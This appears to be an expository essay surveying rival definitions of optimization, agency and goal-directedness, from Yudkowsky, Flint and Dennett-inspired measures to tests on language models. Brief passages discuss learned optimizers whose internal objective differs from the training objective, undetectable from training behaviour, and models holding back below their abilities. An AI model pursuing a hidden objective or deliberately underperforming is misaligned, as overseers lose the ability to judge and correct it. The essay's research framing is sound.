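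Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead defines optimization by how a whole physical system evolves. An optimizing system tends to evolve from any configuration in a broad set, its basin of attraction, towards a smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way. For example, builders with materials and a blueprint will finish the house even if somebody removes a wall at night. Billiard balls eventually come to rest, but moving one changes where they stop, so they are not an optimizing system.

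One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an estimate x by a small step that lowers an error, here (x² − 2)². Each step of his program replaces x with x(1.008 − 0.004x²). If someone changes x to 10 while the program runs, it still reaches √2. If they change x to −1, it settles on −√2, and if they change x to 100, the estimates grow without limit. The program still fits Flint's definition, but its basin runs from 0 to about 15.9 and doesn't include every number the computer can store, as Flint claims.

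Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. They were worried about neural networks that learn to run their own search, with an objective that may differ from the one used to train them. Two networks that behave identically during training could differ in this respect, so observing their behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective.

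### Reading goals from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took behaviour to be enough for agency. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought this was justified whenever it helps us to predict. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already predict the whole path.

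Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Suppose all the device descriptions together give the observed behaviour probability D, and all the agent descriptions together give it probability A. If we initially consider agents and devices equally likely, the probability that we are observing an agent is A / (A + D).

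"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" tests its definition on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path over 900 times more probable than the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles, the device descriptions made its path hundreds of millions of times more probable. When it set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, it counted as an agent if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals, and as a device if it didn't.

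*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on chance. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If we give each direction a probability of one half, the expected log probability of the mouse's move is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If we suppose that the mouse wants the cheese but makes a mistake one time in five, it rises to 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG does not distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it.

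Maximum entropy goal-directedness is named for its model of mistakes. For each level of success, the model uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which is Jaynes's maximum entropy principle applied to actions. If the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score over a chosen set of possible goals.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, proposed in 2020 to measure how hard it is to match a policy's performance, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Roughly, a policy has goal-directed intelligence g if, for some goal, every program that does at least as well is at least g bits longer than the description of the goal. The description includes beliefs about the world as well as preferences. Subtracting the length of this description prevents us from inflating the measure by choosing a complicated goal to fit whatever happened, as in Yudkowsky's coin-toss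 example.

### Adapting and succeeding

Dennett also described agents as systems moved by reasons, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this idea. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse stands on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we make the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will not grow if we widen the pipe.

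Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any kind of system. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they score a policy π by its success in every computable environment at once:

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ V(π, u),

where u ranges over the environments, V(π, u) is the total reward that π can expect in u, and K(u) is the length of the shortest program for u. Simple environments therefore count most. The idea came from Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under the same weights. No computer could run it, but by construction it has the highest possible score.

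### Five test cases

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues against the once-common idea that a system optimizes something if that thing does much better than it would if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap meets this test, because the bottle would soon lose its water without it, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed. Filan concedes that the cap doesn't meet Yudkowsky's full definition, since we can describe it more simply by its shape. That reply doesn't work for his second example, the liver, because a liver is complicated. Filan would earn nothing without his liver, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance.

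Filan later found that the idea also fails in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of case from philosophical debates about moral responsibility. Suppose a robot keeps a room tidy while a second robot stands by, ready to tidy it equally well if the first one stops. The room would be just as tidy without the first robot, but that robot is surely still optimizing.

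The table applies six of the definitions to the bottle cap and four other cases. The chess table lists a good move for every possible position. There are far too many positions for anyone to build it, but it would play very well without calculating anything.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Ball in a bowl | Chess table | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: improbable success that a goal describes best | no | borderline | no | yes | depends on the observer |
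| Flint: robust movement to a small target | no | yes | yes, weakly | yes | yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device | device | borderline | device | agent | borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt | no | only with its designers | no | only with its makers | yes |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | zero | high | high | high | high |

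Some of these verdicts come from the works, such as Flint's on the ball and the cap, and those of Orseau and Kenton and their colleagues on the thermostat. The others follow from applying the definitions, sometimes read generously. For example, the ball scores high on MEG only if we treat its direction as a decision, in which case it rolls towards the bottom as reliably as a perfect mouse runs towards cheese. For Orseau and colleagues it would be a device, because a simple physical rule predicts its path equally well. Both methods depend on how much a goal helps us to predict behaviour, but MEG compares the goal with random choice, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with the best mechanical rule.

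The six definitions agree only on the bottle cap. That is weak evidence that they share a concept, because Flint and Hubinger et al. both discuss Filan's example and wanted their definitions to exclude it. Flint's definition excludes it because the water starts and ends inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and because a drop that gets out doesn't come back. Flint refuses to say whether a liver is an optimizer. He argues that only the whole system of a person in an economy has a target, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

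The definitions differ most clearly on the chess table. Orseau and colleagues discuss the nearest real case, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but anyone can describe it as wanting to win. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, looking up a move isn't search, however good the move is. Kosoy's measure gives even perfect play a low score for the goal of winning at chess, because a short program with unlimited time can find perfect moves by examining every possible continuation.

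Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent, because if we rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, they say that when a program learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the finished program, which has stopped learning, in general is not.

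### Ten bits from one start, four bits from all

Two definitions can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a process can start in any of 1,024 states and end in any of 1,024 outcomes, which we rank from best to worst. System A reaches the best outcome from one particular start and a random outcome from any other. System B reaches the 64th-best outcome from every start, even if we disturb it on the way.

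If we observe both from A's top-ranked start, A scores log₂(1,024/1), or 10 bits, and B scores log₂(1,024/64), or 4 bits. A is therefore the stronger optimizer by Yudkowsky's formula, but it is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition, because its target is no smaller than its basin, while B moves to a single outcome from 1,024 starts.

We could try to remove the conflict by averaging the bits over all the starts. A random outcome scores about 1.4 bits on average, since half of all outcomes score at least one bit, a quarter score at least two, and so on. If all starts are equally likely, A therefore averages about 1.4 bits and B still gets 4. But A scores higher again if its best start occurs more than about 30 per cent of the time, and the formula doesn't specify how likely each start is. The bits and the basins also don't show whether either system searches, so Hubinger and colleagues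 would have to look inside the systems.

### What the proofs connect

Some exact links exist. In 2021 John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, showed that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected description length in a suitable code. Given a utility function u, we assign each outcome x the probability 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An efficient code for these probabilities uses log₂ Z − u(x) bits for x. Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens an outcome's description by one bit, and raising expected utility lowers expected description length by the same amount. For example, if three outcomes have utilities 2, 1 and 1, then Z is 8, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the code words have 1, 2 and 2 bits.

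The result explains why logarithms and exponentials appear so often in this subject. In MEG's models of behaviour, for instance, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected utility. But the link is a translation that works for every utility function, including one that ranks outcomes by how closely they resemble what a bottle cap does, so we can't use it to identify which systems are optimizing. It also doesn't reproduce Yudkowsky's measure in bits, because doubling every utility changes the lengths of the code words but doesn't change the ranking of the outcomes, and so doesn't change his score.

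Like Yudkowsky's measure, MEG can give a lower score when a goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid in which a simulated agent tries to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best possible behaviour scored lower because success became less surprising. But the score stayed high when they used whichever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour, instead of fixing the goal in advance. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its path well.

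A comment on *Selection vs Control*, an essay from 2019, proposes that every system that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. A reply points out that a search can only be as good as the system's model of the world. A route planner with an old map may search perfectly and still send drivers to a bridge that no longer exists. Redrawing the system's boundary to include only the program's memory makes the proposal hold, because the memory does reliably settle on the route that looks best to the program.

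Each of these results connects only two definitions, and only under particular choices. Randomness and learnability have rival groups of definitions, but within each group, theorems show that definitions based on quite different ideas are equivalent. Nobody has proved anything comparable for optimization or agency.

### Scores that depend on the frame

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure uses program length, so it depends on a choice of universal machine. For compression, the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice to a constant. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that no such limit holds for the ranking of agents. Depending on the machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

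A bad machine does much more harm here than in prediction. Suppose the machine gives most of the weight to worlds in which doing nothing earns a small reward and any other action ends all reward forever. AIXI would then do nothing, so it would never try the action that would show its belief to be false. A predictor with an equally odd starting point soon sees its forecasts fail and recovers. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that for AIXI "there can be no invariance theorem". It also considers allowing only machines that a good reference machine can imitate with a short program, but objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

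Other definitions depend on how we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into ordinary ones, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanisms", such as the probability that it slips. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. They write the same model of a mouse with and without mechanism variables, and Kenton's method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The criticism is somewhat more credible because Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

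MEG avoids that choice but requires others. If we let the possible goals include a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the highest score, because its goal can simply be to take the actions it takes. If we leave out its actual goal, its score may be close to zero. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence that the system has goals, though it may still have them.

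David Abel and colleagues generalized this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They list four properties that philosophers and biologists have thought essential to agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adapting to what happens. They argue that whether a system has any of these depends on a frame of reference, which includes where we draw the system's boundary and which goals we allow. The thermostat fits their argument, since whether it adapts depends on whether we count its designers as part of it.

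Frame-dependence need not make a concept useless. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the platform, but physicists have an agreed rule for converting one value into the other. Algorithmic complexity has a weaker safeguard, since changing the reference machine changes its value by at most a constant. For agency, Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that at least one well-known measure has no such safeguard, and nobody has supplied a conversion rule for the others. Until someone does, a statement of how agentic a system is needs to specify the frame.

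### Measuring language models

Researchers have nevertheless begun to measure goal-directedness in language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text. MEG is of little use when applied to the text itself, for the reason just given. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined goal-directedness in 2025 as how much a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. They first tested models on small tasks, such as estimating the height of a block from unreliable measurements. From the results they predicted how well each model could do on a larger task that combined the small ones, such as building a tall tower, and compared the prediction with the model's actual performance.

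In tests, most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of what their abilities allowed. Urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real property of the model. Newer models have since replaced the tested ones, so the method now matters more than the scores.

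This measure can disagree with all the earlier ones. Suppose acting at random earns 0 points, a weak model earns the 50 it is capable of, and a strong model earns 80 of the 100 it is capable of. The weak model is more goal-directed by this measure, because it used all of its ability and the strong one used only 80 per cent. By Yudkowsky's formula the strong model is the better optimizer, because fewer outcomes are as good as the one it reached. This measure is more useful to someone who suspects a model of holding back, and Yudkowsky's is more useful to someone worried about what a model could do to the world.

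People also use "agent" more loosely for AI products that carry out tasks. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the usual conditions for calling an AI system an agent are much weaker than those for people, and that researchers still dispute them. It bases its definition on Kenton and colleagues' idea of adaptation.

### Who borrowed from whom

These definitions would be poor evidence of capture even if they agreed, because their authors drew on each other's work and often collaborated. Flint, Filan and Abram Demski (in *Selection vs Control*) were all responding to Yudkowsky's blog essay. Filan credits Demski with the bottle cap example. Flint says his work was inspired by Demski's work with Scott Garrabrant, who is also one of Hubinger's co-authors. Legg worked on both the universal intelligence definition and the agents and devices definition. Everitt worked on the definition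 by adaptation, on MEG and on the tests of language models.

The definitions also share starting ideas. Orseau, Kenton, MacDermott and their colleagues all set out to make Dennett's view precise, and Yudkowsky presents his point about message length as a test of when to take the intentional stance. Most of the definitions express a goal as a ranking or a utility function. If some goals, such as keeping a promise whatever the consequences, don't take that form, those definitions would all miss them.

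Nearly all the definitions also need a baseline, but they use different ones. Yudkowsky compares the outcome with a random one, MacDermott and colleagues compare actions with random actions, and Orseau and colleagues compare an agent with a device. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) puts several proposals into one setting with an explicit default, such as what we expect to happen if nobody acts. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes counts as 10 bits of optimization if all were equally likely by default, but only 1 bit if that outcome would have happened half the time anyway. The essay raises the possibility that optimization has a universal measure, as information does in bits. Measuring optimization in bits doesn't provide one by itself, because people using different defaults will get different numbers.

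We should usually give less weight to agreement between definitions that have so much in common. These definitions draw on the same philosopher and share a few test cases and some authors, but they still disagree about a thermostat. That disagreement is harder to explain away than one between definitions developed independently.

### No single concept, or no analysis yet

One explanation is that "optimization" covers more than one thing, which Demski proposes to split into selection and control. A selection process, such as a program that tries many designs and keeps the best, can examine each option, and only its final choice matters. A controller, such as a guided missile, gets one attempt, and every move matters. The options in selection are given, so we can compare the result with a random choice from them, but for control we have to imagine what else could have happened, which leads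 to the arguments about baselines. By this account, Hubinger and colleagues defined selection, and most of the disputes about thermostats and plants concern control.

A chess program belongs to both categories, because it searches through possible moves to make one good move in a real game. Demski considers whether the distinction is therefore between ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system, and admits to being somewhat confused about it. Even so, splitting the concept removes some of the conflict. The thermostat passes if we ask whether a room will return to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but fails if we ask whether it would cope with a rewired heater. Both answers are correct, so there is no further question of whether the thermostat "really" optimizes.

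The other explanation is that there is a concept to capture but nobody has analysed it properly, as with calculability before Turing. Filan still wants a definition that would let us tell from a program's code, without running it, whether the program optimizes. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

Kenton and colleagues have come closest to an argument like Turing's. They start from a premise most people would accept, that an agent acts for reasons, and infer that it would act differently if the reasons changed. But Turing's premises about the clerk almost completely determined his definition, whereas the premise about reasons leaves open whether to include a system's designers and which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues reached a different definition from nearly the same starting point.

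The two explanations fit different parts of the evidence. For optimization in general, the case for several concepts is good, since we can define and check search, robustness and improbability separately. But people who worry that a trained neural network has acquired a goal of its own want to know what it will do in situations nobody has tested. Hubinger and colleagues would look for a search inside the network, while Kenton and colleagues would change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts. If both methods reliably predicted the same behaviour in new situations, that would be some evidence of a common concept. Researchers could test this on networks small enough to analyse in detail.
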